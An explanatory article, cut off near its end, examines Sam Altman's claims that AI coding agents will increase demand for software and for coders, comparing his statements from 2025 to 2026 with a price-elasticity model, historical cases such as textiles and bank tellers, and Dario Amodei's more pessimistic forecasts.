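# Sam Altman's claim that AI will make coders busier, not replace them

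## What Altman said, and what he had said before

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. In an October 2026 interview with the podcaster Matthew Berman, Altman argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will increase the demand for software and for the people who make it. He also said he hopes AI will identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within a couple of years. The argument about software runs against a common fear, that machines which write code will put coders out of work. (A coder is anyone who earns a living by designing, writing or maintaining software. Programmer, developer and software engineer mean much the same thing.)

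### The interview

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, when it was a nonprofit research lab, and was president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). Berman spent nine years founding and running a company called Sonar, and now runs Forward Future with his co-founder, Nick Wentz. Forward Future publishes tutorials, news analysis and interviews about AI. AI Engineer's profile *Matthew Berman* mentions a 2025 interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and a feature on coding agents with Thomas Dohmke, then head of the code-hosting site GitHub. The first guest on Forward Future's interview podcast was an OpenAI employee, who talked about OpenAI's coding product, Codex (Forward Future, 2026).

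The written record of their conversation is thin. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years*, published on 22 October 2026, summarizes the disease remarks in a few paragraphs and omits the coding remarks. Those are on record only in outline, so their exact wording is uncertain, as are any dates or conditions Altman attached to them.

Altman expressed a hope about disease, not a forecast. He linked it to AI's progress on hard mathematics problems and said that testing and regulatory review would still take time after anyone found a candidate treatment. In EconoTimes' summary, the closest he came to a view about jobs was a comment on mathematicians. He suggested they could spend more of their time interpreting machine-generated results and turning them into proofs people can understand, and that human judgment would still help decide which findings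 matter. He had earlier described coders' work in much the same way.

### What a coding agent is

The fear of replacement comes mostly from coding agents. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software task in ordinary language, such as adding a button that exports invoices to a spreadsheet, and then writes, runs and corrects the code itself. OpenAI's agent is Codex, and its rival Anthropic sells one called Claude Code. An agent combines a large language model, the same kind of program that answers questions in ChatGPT, with tools that let it open files and run commands. It reads the relevant parts of an existing program, drafts a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes dozens of times, until the tests pass or it stops. A coder may or may not then check the result. Earlier AI tools mostly completed the line a coder was typing, so a person had to be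 present for every step. With an agent, the person's work shifts to deciding what to build and judging whether the result is any good.

In March 2025, Altman told the technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, that an agent is something that can go off autonomously and "do a real chunk of work for you". He said nobody was really doing agentic coding yet, and that the obstacle was the models, not the products around them.

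His position changed quickly. Four months later he told a banking conference that he had asked one of OpenAI's upcoming models to make the lights and music in his house do a particular thing. The work would once have taken him days, he said, but the model did almost all of it in five minutes, for what was probably less than a dollar of computing. A year earlier, he said, it would have meant paying a very good programmer for 20 or 40 hours (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). In January 2026 he admitted that he had sworn never to give Codex unsupervised access to his computer, then gave in after about two hours, according to Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), a detailed summary of a question-and-answer session with software builders. These are anecdotes about his own company's products and are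 weak evidence of how well agents do other people's work, but they do explain why his answers about coders' jobs changed over those months.

### Three claims in one headline

The statement that AI will make coders busier and won't replace them joins three separate claims:

1. People and companies will want more software.
2. Employers will pay more people to make it.
3. Each of those people will have more to do.

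One of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose a firm with ten coders buys them all coding agents, triples the amount of software it ships, and lets six of them go, while the remaining four work evenings. The firm produces more software and its coders are busier, but six people have lost their jobs.

A simple division connects the amount of software to the number of coders. Write *Q* for the amount of software that customers will pay coders to make in a year, and *P* for the amount one coder can make in that year. Then the number of coders the work requires is

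*N = Q / P*

Coding agents raise *P*. They should also raise *Q* by making software cheaper, and the dispute about jobs is over which rises faster. If each coder becomes ten times as productive while demand grows fivefold, employers need half as many coders. If demand grows twentyfold, they need twice as many. Either outcome is consistent with "The world wants more software", which is only about *Q*.

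"Want" is also ambiguous, because it can include things people would take only if they were free. Coders' jobs depend on how much software customers will pay for and how much of that money goes to human workers.

"Busier" is also ambiguous. It can mean that each coder produces more, which is just a rise in *P* and follows almost automatically from a better tool. It can also mean longer hours, more pressure, or more unfinished projects at once. A coder could produce ten times as much and still go home at four. Altman tends to use the word in a way that covers both meanings, though the difference matters a lot to coders.

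### From March 2025 to August 2026

Altman has been answering versions of this question for at least a year and a half, and the earliest of these answers is the least reassuring. In a March 2025 Stratechery interview, Thompson raised a forecast then going around the industry that AI would write 99% of code by about the end of the year. Altman replied that the share was probably already past half in many companies. Thompson then asked whether OpenAI should still be hiring software engineers. Altman said his basic assumption was that each engineer would "do much, much more for a while", after which "maybe we do need less software engineers".

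Altman clearly expected coders to have more to do. He suggested that AI would not reduce the number of coders for now but might later, and he gave no date for the change. Asked what a school-leaver should do, he said to get really good at using AI tools, which he called the new version of the advice from his own youth to get really good at coding.

In July 2025 Altman no longer expressed doubt about numbers. He was speaking on stage with Michelle Bowman, the US central bank's vice chair for supervision, to a room of bankers, when Peter Hooper of Deutsche Bank asked to hear more about where jobs would disappear and where they would appear. Altman said customer support was a category that was simply gone, and gave programmers as an example of the opposite. He reckoned that the world wants a hundred times more software, "maybe a thousand times more", and that each programmer could now perhaps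 write ten times as much. Programmers would earn three times as much, he said, and everyone would be happy. He added that their salaries in Silicon Valley were rising fast, and so were expectations.

This is Altman's strongest statement in favour of all three claims, and the only one with numbers. Under the formula, if *Q* rises 100-fold and *P* rises tenfold, the world needs ten times as many coders. If *Q* rises 1,000-fold with the same rise in *P*, it needs a hundred times as many. There are already tens of millions of coders, so that would mean billions of people. Altman presumably didn't mean this. Either the thousandfold figure describes how much software people would want at a price close to zero, or most of the extra software comes from somewhere other than paid coders.

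Another passage in the same Federal Reserve transcript makes Altman's optimism about coders harder to sustain. Earlier in the conversation, while comparing the future cost of parcels and programs, he said that getting an application written might have cost $100,000 in 2020 and might cost ten cents in 2030, a millionfold fall. If the world then bought a thousand times as many applications, it would spend a thousandth as much on them in total. That would leave no room for more coders on triple pay, at least for the kind of application he had in mind. Both figures came with a "maybe", the ten-cent price is for 2030 while the tripled pay has no date, and a small application is very different from the software that runs a bank. But the two predictions can't both hold for the same market. Total spending depends on how far prices fall as well as how much demand grows, and Altman's optimism about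 coders accounts only for demand.

He also told the same audience not to rely too heavily on any of this. He said he liked to remind people inside OpenAI that "no one knows what happens next," and that smart-sounding predictions about the economy deserved suspicion. The tenfold productivity gain was first mentioned in the conversation as something OpenAI was hearing from programmers, but he treated it as fact when he answered Hooper.

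The January 2026 town hall opened with the question of whether AI would kill software engineering jobs by making code much cheaper. According to Stellar Moments, Altman answered firmly that it would not. He said the job would change a great deal, but far more people would create far more value, as had happened each time engineering tools improved. Tarre (2026), in *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*, reported that he described a shift from typing and debugging code towards directing general models that produce it on demand.

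In this answer, Altman broadened the meaning of "engineer". He predicted that most people will use software written for one person or a handful of people, and will keep customising it. If that counts as software engineering, he said, then a greater share of the world's economic output will come from software engineering. Whether it should count is questionable, because an accountant who has an agent build a tool for her own reconciliations is making software, but nobody is paying her as a coder. In September 2026 he was still enthusiastic about such people, telling Axios (2026) that this is the revenge of the "idea guy" who has a plan and no technical skill.

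To account for software that people make for themselves, let *T* be all the software people want and *s* the share they make themselves with agents. Paid coders make only the rest, so *Q = (1 − s) × T*. Suppose the total grows a hundredfold and coders become ten times as productive, as Altman suggested in July 2025. The number of coders then stays the same if people make 90% of the new total for themselves, and falls if they make more than that. If it falls, Altman would be right about the growth in software and right that more people than ever are making it, but the headline about coders would be wrong. Stellar Moments made a similar point in its comments on the town hall, saying that more people doing engineering is different from today's engineers keeping their jobs.

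At the same event, someone asked Altman about hiring at OpenAI. He said the company planned to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because it expected to do much more with fewer people (Gairola, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*). He preferred this to hiring aggressively and then laying people off once AI took over their tasks. OpenAI was still adding staff, and he was talking about the whole company rather than its coders, so the remark isn't evidence that OpenAI needs fewer engineers than before. It does show that a company with heavy use of coding agents and very high demand for its software decided it could grow its output faster than its headcount.

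At the town hall, Altman gave one reason to doubt even the claim about demand. He recalled that founders at Y Combinator always thought building the product would be the hard part, when the hard part was getting anyone to care about it. He said AI has widened that gap, because building has become easy while people's attention is as scarce as ever. If so, the world can use only so many programs, however cheap they get. This limit applies less to software that runs in the background or serves one person, which may be why he emphasized personal tools so much.

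His next widely reported statement was much broader. In May 2026 Altman said that the rapid development and adoption of AI would not lead to a global "jobs apocalypse", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). This gives little support to any of the three claims, because coders are a small part of the workforce and half of them could lose their jobs without such an apocalypse. In July he added that everyone would be "much busier" than they expected in a world with superintelligence, according to Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...* (2026). That statement is only about how much each person has to do.

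In late August 2026, Altman gave an interview to the podcaster David Senra, which two articles on the Chinese business site Huxiu describe. He admitted that he had expected GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, to upend the software industry almost at once. It didn't, and he concluded that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026) ("We overestimated how fast AI would change the world"). Companies kept buying from the same suppliers, and people kept using the same tools. Altman gave himself as an example: he had given Codex free use of his computer, but he was still opening emails one by one, copying and pasting, and keeping a to-do list by hand.

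In the other account, Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访：AI还没有到iPhone时刻，不缺技术缺交互* (2026), Altman disagrees with Tobi Lütke, the head of the shopping-software company Shopify, who thinks every business will be reshuffled in 2026. Altman called inertia a good feature because it makes the transition slower and smoother, and said everybody had been too optimistic about timing. He also predicted the largest small-business boom in history.

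The August interview is probably the most useful source here for judging the claim about jobs. It contains no forecast about coders, but it offers another explanation for anything good that has happened to them so far. If employers kept their coders on between 2023 and 2026, the reason could be that cheaper software brought in more work, as Altman argued to the bankers, or that employers are slow to change. Both explanations fit the same payroll figures, but the jobs would last only if new demand was the reason.

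### Whether he has contradicted himself

Much of the apparent conflict between the statements disappears if they cover different periods. "More for a while, then perhaps fewer" and "the world wants a thousand times more software" can both be true if the first describes twenty years and the second describes five. Slow adoption lengthens the "while". A reader could combine the statements into a consistent view that agents will make coders more valuable for some years, that demand will absorb most of what they produce, and that at some unknown point agents will need so little help that employers want fewer people.

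But Altman hasn't said this about coders since March 2025, and his July 2025 and January 2026 answers leave out the "at some point". He has also told a story that fits the pessimistic ending well. At the banking conference he described how, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a human and a computer playing together were for a time stronger than either alone, until computers got so good that the human only made things worse. He said this period lasted two or three months, though chess historians would say years. He was worried there about society handing its decisions over to AI, and at the town hall he said he suspected scientific research would follow a similar path. It isn't obvious why coding would be exempt. His consolation about chess is that more people enjoy it than ever, but that doesn't carry over to coding, because people watch chess for the players and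 hardly anyone cares who wrote the software they use.

The slower hiring at OpenAI is easier to reconcile with the rest of what Altman said. A company can need fewer people for each product while the number of companies grows, as it would in a small-business boom. It is less clear whether those small businesses would hire coders. Altman's favourite example of an early ChatGPT user, which he also gave to the bankers, was an Uber driver with a struggling side business. The driver used the chatbot for contracts, customer emails and marketing because he couldn't afford to pay anyone. Altman pointed out that this didn't take anyone's job, but it also didn't create one for a lawyer or a marketer.

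Altman's statements about prices and pay are inconsistent over any time span. If an application costs ten cents in 2030, coders will have to earn their living from something other than writing applications. They may well do so, but Altman has described the new work only in general terms, as directing models and deciding what they should make.

### The objection from commercial interest

OpenAI sells coding agents, so Altman has good reason to reassure coders about them. Coders choose many of their own tools, and their employers would rather avoid conflict with them. He has reason to reassure politicians too, because they decide how much to regulate AI. Axios' *Altman plans D.C. push to "democratize" AI economic benefits* previewed his trip to Washington, where he was to speak about jobs at a Federal Reserve conference, and reported that an adviser described his message as a "third path" between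 the bulls and the doomers. That sounds like a carefully prepared position. A news report on the July 2025 talk, preserved in News Sniffer's *OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job categories will disappear*, was harsher, and portrayed him as casting OpenAI as indispensable to humanity's technological future.

*Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's Chinese account of another podcast interview, reports Altman as saying that OpenAI really wants to sell AI as a platform for others to build on, and that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training its models. Revenue on that scale requires an enormous amount of use. A world that wants a thousand times more software would buy a great deal of AI, whether or not it employed any more coders. OpenAI's financial interest is therefore most directly in the claim about demand, and the cheerful claim about jobs helps to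 make it welcome.

A speaker's interest in a claim doesn't make it false; the claim has to be checked against the evidence. Nor does Altman's interest predict his reassuring message as neatly as the objection assumes. A finance director deciding whether to buy ten thousand subscriptions would probably prefer to hear that agents save on salaries. Altman has a message for that customer too. At the town hall, he warned that companies that don't adopt AI aggressively will eventually lose to "a fully AI company" with computers and no people. He conceded that this sounded self-serving. The warning is also hard to reconcile with more jobs for coders.

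The objection does establish that his word alone shouldn't move anyone much when it serves his interest, so his remarks that don't serve it deserve somewhat more attention. One is his suggestion in March 2025 that the world may one day need fewer engineers. Another is his August admission that customers are changing their habits more slowly than he had expected, which is awkward for someone borrowing and building on the strength of future demand. The hiring slowdown probably isn't a third, though it looks like one, because "we do more with fewer people" is also an advertisement.

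His expertise is also uneven. He sees new models before the public does, so he is worth listening to on how much a coder with an agent will be able to produce. His inside knowledge helps him much less in predicting how much software the world will pay for and how much of the money will reach coders, because those depend on customers and employers.

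## The case that cheaper software means more work for coders

The argument that cheap code is good for coders predates Altman's claim. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI tools, raised it when coding agents barely existed. He suggested, as one possibility, that if the price of code falls, demand for custom software might rise so much that companies need more engineers than before. By 2026 many people in the industry treated this as close to an economic law, usually calling it the "Jevons paradox". The name comes from the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

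### From a cheaper project to another coder

A company might have a list of 100 pieces of software it wants. Each would cost $200,000 to build, all of it coders' pay, and only five are worth more than that, so the company builds those five for $1 million. The other 95 would still be useful. One might match supplier invoices to deliveries and save somebody a day a week, but that isn't worth $200,000.

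Suppose coding agents cut the cost of each project to $20,000. If 80 of the 100 projects are worth building at that price, the company spends $1.6 million and needs 60% more coding time than before, even though each project takes a tenth as much. If only 30 are worth building, it spends $600,000 and needs 40% less coding time than before.

Aaron Levie, who runs the document-management company Box, expects cheaper software to create more work for engineers across the whole economy. In O'Reilly's *The World Needs More Software Engineers* (2026), he argues that engineers have mostly worked at technology companies because software projects cost too much to justify elsewhere. If agents make an engineer two to ten times as productive, projects in marketing, legal and accounting departments become worth the cost. Willison (2025) quotes Levie's earlier, broader prediction that most future AI use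 will be for things nobody does today, including "the software projects that wouldn't have been started". Addy Osmani, in *The Efficiency Paradox*, calls this latent demand, meaning that people already wanted the software but nobody could afford to make it for them.

More projects help coders only if coders still do some of the work. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), makes the most careful argument that they will. It describes software work as a sandwich with coding in the middle. Before the coding, someone decides what to build and specifies it. Afterwards, someone tests the code, connects it to other systems, maintains it and answers for it when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI agents reduce the coding but leave the work before and after it mostly unchanged.

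Deciding what to build takes knowledge of users, managers, competitors and sometimes regulators. Delivering it takes someone who will be accountable for mistakes, such as errors in a payroll. Better models don't obviously remove either need. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will hand more decisions to agents, but argue that a decision any company can hand over gives none of them an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. The coder's job becomes mostly keeping the AI under control, much as a crane operator controls the machine that does the lifting.

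### Who else believes it

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues more broadly that work grows with productivity. "We're busier than ever because we have more ideas to pursue," he said in an April 2026 interview with Fore (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says this career path will thrive*. TechRadar quotes him calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", because any company would want more software engineers if each could generate an enormous amount of productive work.

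Higher average output per engineer is a weaker reason to hire than it sounds, because employers care about what the next engineer would add. Ten engineers with AI agents may already be building everything the company can sell, in which case an eleventh would add little.

Tim O'Reilly, whose company publishes books and courses for programmers, agrees with Levie for a more practical reason. He sees so much bad software and so many clumsy office procedures that laying off the people who could fix them makes no sense to him. He concedes that the data on coders' jobs are more mixed than the encouraging hiring figures that prompted their conversation. GitLab, which sells tools to software teams, was also optimistic in May 2026. Willison (2026) advised readers to be very skeptical of GitLab's view, since its share price had halved in a year and its business depends on software engineering continuing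 to grow.

Nvidia and Box have similar commercial reasons to be optimistic. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't sell coding tools, and neither does James Bessen, an economist at Boston University. His *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from two centuries of industrial history. We need a better way to test the argument than asking who profits from it.

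### How much demand has to grow

The number of jobs depends on how many extra projects a lower price brings in. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is above 1, a lower price raises total spending.

The earlier formula for the number of coders, *N = Q / P*, didn't connect demand with output per coder, and price does. From here on, write *A* for output per coder, so that *p* can stand for price. Suppose coders' labour is the only cost of making software, and competition forces sellers to charge no more than it costs them. With a wage of *w*, the price of a unit of software is

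*p = w / A*

Suppose too that the quantity customers buy is proportional to the price to the power −ε, with a constant *k* for the size of the market:

*Q = k × p^(−ε)*

The number of coders is *Q / A*. Putting the price into the demand formula gives

*N = k × w^(−ε) × A^(ε − 1)*

If pay stays the same, software output grows by a factor of *A^ε*, but each unit takes only 1/*A* as much labour. The number of coders therefore changes by a factor of *A^(ε − 1)*, so employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

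If AI agents make each coder ten times as productive, the effect on employment depends on ε, the price elasticity of demand for software. At ε = 1.5, employment rises to about 3.2 times its previous level. At ε = 1, it stays the same. At ε = 0.5, it falls to about 0.32 times its previous level, so about two in three coders lose their jobs. Software output rises in all three cases.

If one programmer can do the work of five, the formula predicts that companies will fire 80% of their programmers only if ε is zero, meaning that customers wouldn't buy a single extra program at a fifth of the price. Pessimists often make that assumption about demand, and Cal Newport describes the common fear of such cuts in *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*. Kent Beck, a veteran programmer, remarks in *Programming Deflation* that economics gives two contradictory answers: fewer programmers because machines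 replace labour, and more because people find more uses for cheaper programs. The formula includes both effects, and the value of ε determines which is larger.

Altman's figures from July 2025 imply a very high price elasticity of demand (ε). For a tenfold rise in productivity to raise demand a hundredfold through price alone, ε has to be 2. If coders' pay also triples, as he predicted, the price falls only to 30% of its old level, and ε has to be about 3.8.

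The number of coders can't triple overnight. If it couldn't change at all, a tenfold productivity gain at ε = 1.5 would raise their pay to about 2.2 times its old level. Employers would presumably also press them to work longer hours, which is one way strong demand could make coders "busier" in the unpleasant sense.

### When coders are only part of the cost

Software projects always have costs besides coders' labour, including designers, managers, servers, salespeople, lawyers and the time customers' staff spend learning the new system. AI agents add computing costs.

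Suppose coders' labour is half the original cost of software and the other half stays fixed per unit. A tenfold gain in coders' productivity cuts labour from 50% to 5% of the original cost, so the price falls to 55% of its old level instead of 10%. At ε = 1.5, software output rises about 2.5 times, but each unit needs only a tenth as much coding, so employment falls to about 25% of its old level. In the simple model, employment tripled at the same elasticity.

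| ε | Coders' employment after a tenfold productivity gain, coders' labour the whole cost | The same, coders' labour half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.60 |

(Employment is 1 before the change.)

In the right-hand column, the number of coders stays the same only if a 45% price cut raises output tenfold, which requires an ε of about 3.9. Economists would call demand that responsive very unusual, though perhaps not impossible for something with as many uses as software.

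The general rule behind this result is that a further small gain in productivity adds jobs only while ε, multiplied by coders' current share of the total cost, is above 1. When coders are half the cost, ε has to be above 2 for the first gains to add jobs. Their share shrinks as they get more productive, falling from half to one-eleventh after a tenfold gain. At ε = 3, employment would rise by about 19% as productivity doubled, return to its starting level when productivity had grown a little over fourfold, and be 40% below that level at tenfold. Coding jobs could therefore increase for a few years but still decline over a decade, even if demand for software never weakens.

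The assumption that other costs stay fixed is probably too pessimistic, since AI may also help the designers, salespeople and lawyers. If their half of the cost fell by 50%, the price would fall to 0.30 and the break-even ε to about 1.9. Coding jobs are therefore more likely to grow if AI also makes everyone else in the software business more productive.

### Why human bottlenecks help less than they seem to

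Elastic demand leads to more work for people only if employers can't easily use the technology in place of them, a condition set out in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). Economists measure how easily they can do so with the elasticity of substitution. When it is low, human work and machine work are complements, like a driver and a lorry, so a better machine is of limited use without the person. Narayanan and Kapoor think software meets both conditions: demand is highly elastic, and AI doesn't substitute well for engineers.

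Some evidence suggests that AI and human effort are complements. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between them. In a standard textbook formula that gives the two equal weight, a tenfold improvement in the AI would raise output by only about 26% if human effort stayed the same. With an elasticity of 5, output would rise about fivefold. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found a human bottleneck in code review, where a coder checks a proposed change before it goes into the product. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

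These bottlenecks protect coders, but they also stop software from getting very cheap. Narayanan and Kapoor cite studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code. If agents made that part instant and free and left the rest of the job unchanged, output per coder would rise to between about 1.1 and 2.6 times its current level, far short of tenfold. With the 26% gain from the textbook formula, and coders' labour as the only cost, employment would rise by about 12% at ε = 1.5 and fall by about 11% at ε = 0.5.

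So the claim that people remain essential supports a forecast of modest change much better than one of a boom. A boom requires the human part of each project to be small enough for software to become very cheap, yet impossible to remove. That could happen. If specifying and checking a program took a tenth of the time that the whole job now takes, and agents did everything else, coders would be ten times as productive and still indispensable. But their jobs would then depend on that last tenth, and an agent that learned to do half of it would double *A* again.

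### What the model leaves out

The formula *p = w / A* ties price to cost more closely than real software markets do. Once a program exists, copying it costs almost nothing, and a company whose customers can't easily switch can keep its price high after its costs fall. The model fits custom software best, where a customer pays for a particular piece of work. In mass-market software, cheaper development mostly lets more rivals enter, and customers have to notice the new products before they can buy them.

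The formula also leaves out timing. Coders' productivity could jump within months of a new model's release, while a hospital or an insurer might take years to identify newly affordable projects, approve a budget and reorganize around the results. Coders could lose jobs in the meantime even if ε is well above 1. Buyers might also put off purchases if they expect software to cost half as much next year. This is the usual worry about falling prices, and presumably why Beck chose the word "deflation".

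*N* also doesn't distinguish one coder from another. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) describes three ways in which coding assistance changes a firm's need for labour: the firm makes more software, each existing task takes less work, and the firm divides tasks differently among roles and levels of seniority. The formula covers the first two but leaves out the third. A firm could replace three beginners with three veterans without changing *N*. Raymond and Dillon find that hiring fell mainly in junior roles heavy in coding.

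The model omits some effects that would strengthen the optimists' case. It treats software as one unchanging product that gets cheaper, but AI may also make software better, or make possible kinds that nobody could build before at any price. That would raise *k*, the size of the market, and could create coding jobs even with ε below 1. Other omitted effects would strengthen the pessimists' case, above all the software that people will make for themselves with an agent and no coder. In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, Stephan Schmidt (2026) accepts that cheaper code means more software but still expects fewer developers, partly for this reason.

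None of this settles the value of ε, which the derivation identifies as the quantity to measure. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats the Jevons paradox as a useful way to think about software and says that whether demand will grow by more than costs fall is an empirical question, which seems right.

### Coal, cloth and cash machines

Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, when Britain worried about running out of coal. As Newport recounts, he predicted that total coal consumption would rise as engines burned less coal for the same work, although one might expect the supply to last longer. He reasoned that people would find more uses for steam power once it took less coal, and total consumption did rise.

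The formula works the same way with coal in place of coders. But however efficient a steam engine became, it still needed coal, while coding agents may eventually finish some projects without any coder. The coal example shows that efficiency can increase the use of a resource, but it can't show that coders are the resource that will be used more, since that might be computing power instead.

Osmani thinks the pattern is so consistent, from coal to computing to cloud infrastructure, that the burden of proof should shift to anyone who doubts it. His examples are all things people consume, though, not occupations. Farming is a counterexample, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. Machines made farm workers vastly more productive, but people could eat only so much more, and most of the jobs disappeared. They argue that software is different because the amount produced has grown a millionfold and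 a modern car contains about a hundred million lines of code.

Bessen's work is a better guide because it is about workers. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) follows the American textile, steel and car industries over two centuries. In each of them, productivity and employment rose together for decades, and then employment fell while productivity kept rising. Bessen attributes this to a change in the elasticity of demand. In the 19th century cloth was expensive and most people owned little of it, so they bought much more whenever the price fell. By the middle of the 20th century closets were full, as Bessen puts it in his more recent paper, and lower prices no longer increased sales much.

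An example shows why this shape might be common. Suppose customers would take 100 units of a product if it were free, and buy one fewer for every dollar added to the price. At $90 they buy 10 units, which takes 10 workers. Now suppose productivity rises and the price falls in proportion. At $50 customers buy 50 units, and employment peaks at about 28 workers. At $10 they buy 90 units, which again takes only 10 workers. At $1 they buy 99 units, which takes about one worker. The technology improves in the same way throughout, but employment eventually falls because customers already have most of what they want.

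Bessen thinks software is still at the stage where higher productivity adds jobs. He calculates that US software output has been growing by about 9.3% a year, faster than output per developer, even though growth in output per developer rose to 6.0% a year after 2022. From this he infers that demand is elastic. The inference is weaker than it looks, because demand also grew for reasons unrelated to price, as people bought smartphones, shops moved online, and companies got richer. Those changes would have raised output even if elasticity had been low, and his figures don't separate their effect from that of cheaper software.

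He also asks why a "mere 50 percent improvement" in productivity should eliminate jobs when output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025 without doing so. That is a fair question about a 50% improvement, but the precedent is much less reassuring for the tenfold improvement Altman talks about, which would be six times the gain of those 22 years and could arrive in a fraction of the time.

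Bessen is also known for his account of bank tellers, which optimists about AI like to cite. Cash machines took over the teller's main task, and the number of tellers in a typical urban American branch fell from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in cities. Together, these changes left urban branches with about 93% as many tellers as before, so teller employment held up well given the automation, but it didn't grow. Fortune (2026) points out that cash machines didn't increase teller employment in the long run, and that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even while the wider accounting industry grew. Something similar has happened within software, where Bessen notes that the job title "computer programmer" has been declining for decades.

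Bessen names two developments that could end the growth in developers' jobs: customers might stop wanting new or better software, or companies might become able to produce it without human labour. He expects neither soon. Altman told the bankers in 2025 that people "seem to want unlimited stuff" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*), and if that is true of software, customers may never stop wanting more. Demand for cloth took more than a century to satisfy, so several generations of mill workers could spend their whole careers while mill jobs were still increasing. But if agents make software cheaper as fast as Altman expects, a coder who starts work in 2026 could see the number of coding jobs rise and then fall before turning forty.

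## The case that AI will leave fewer jobs for coders

Dario Amodei expects office jobs, including coding jobs, to start disappearing much sooner than that. He was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left at the end of 2020 to co-found Anthropic. He has been the best-known pessimist about AI and jobs since the spring of 2025, though his message has changed about as often as Altman's.

### Amodei's forecasts

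In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Even then, he thought, coders would have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the result was secure. While they had such work, he expected AI to make them more productive. But he said of these remaining tasks that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems". Altman, the head of a rival company, said much the same to Thompson that month.

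Two months later, Amodei said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The article listed technology among the professions at risk. According to the article, employers would first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace the staff they have. Beginners would be affected first because they are the ones looking for openings.

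Amodei seems to have missed the nearer deadline in his forecast about code but met the later one, at least at Anthropic. Seven months after he made the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that AI probably wasn't writing 90% of the code even there. By January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had not written a line of code by hand for more than two months. He had submitted 49 finished changes in two days and put the share of code written by AI elsewhere in the company at "pretty much 100%", Fortune (2026) reported. The forecast has not come true everywhere, and in a June 2026 essay Amodei claimed only that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies.

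Anthropic's engineers still had jobs, but some had moved from writing code to editing what the AI wrote. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of the work.

Amodei's forecast about unemployment runs until May 2030, and so far there is little sign of it coming true. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026), Peter McCrory, Anthropic's own head of economics, found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. McCrory also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably in the following year. But he did find that employers were hiring fewer young people in the most exposed jobs, which is where Amodei expected the trouble to start.

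In May 2026 Amodei sounded more optimistic. He told a financial audience in New York that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. But he also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could strain the economy in strange ways, as Lichtenberg reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026). A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that there is "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss whatever anyone does, because AI broadly replicates human thinking.

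Amodei has products to sell too, and as critics have told him, warning that they could replace half of all junior staff is also a claim about how good they are. But some people with less to gain share his worry. In April, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) listed the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and the economist Anton Korinek among them. Korinek thinks human labour could become "optional for the economy" if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, included severe white-collar job losses in one of his three scenarios for AI, according to Fortune (2026). Schmidt, who writes about programming, is on the same side.

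### If agents do the whole job

Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich protects coders' jobs only if agents do only the coding in the middle, but agents already do some of the testing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei describes the "powerful AI" he thinks could be one or two years away, or considerably further off. It would be able to write difficult programs from scratch and work alone for days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.

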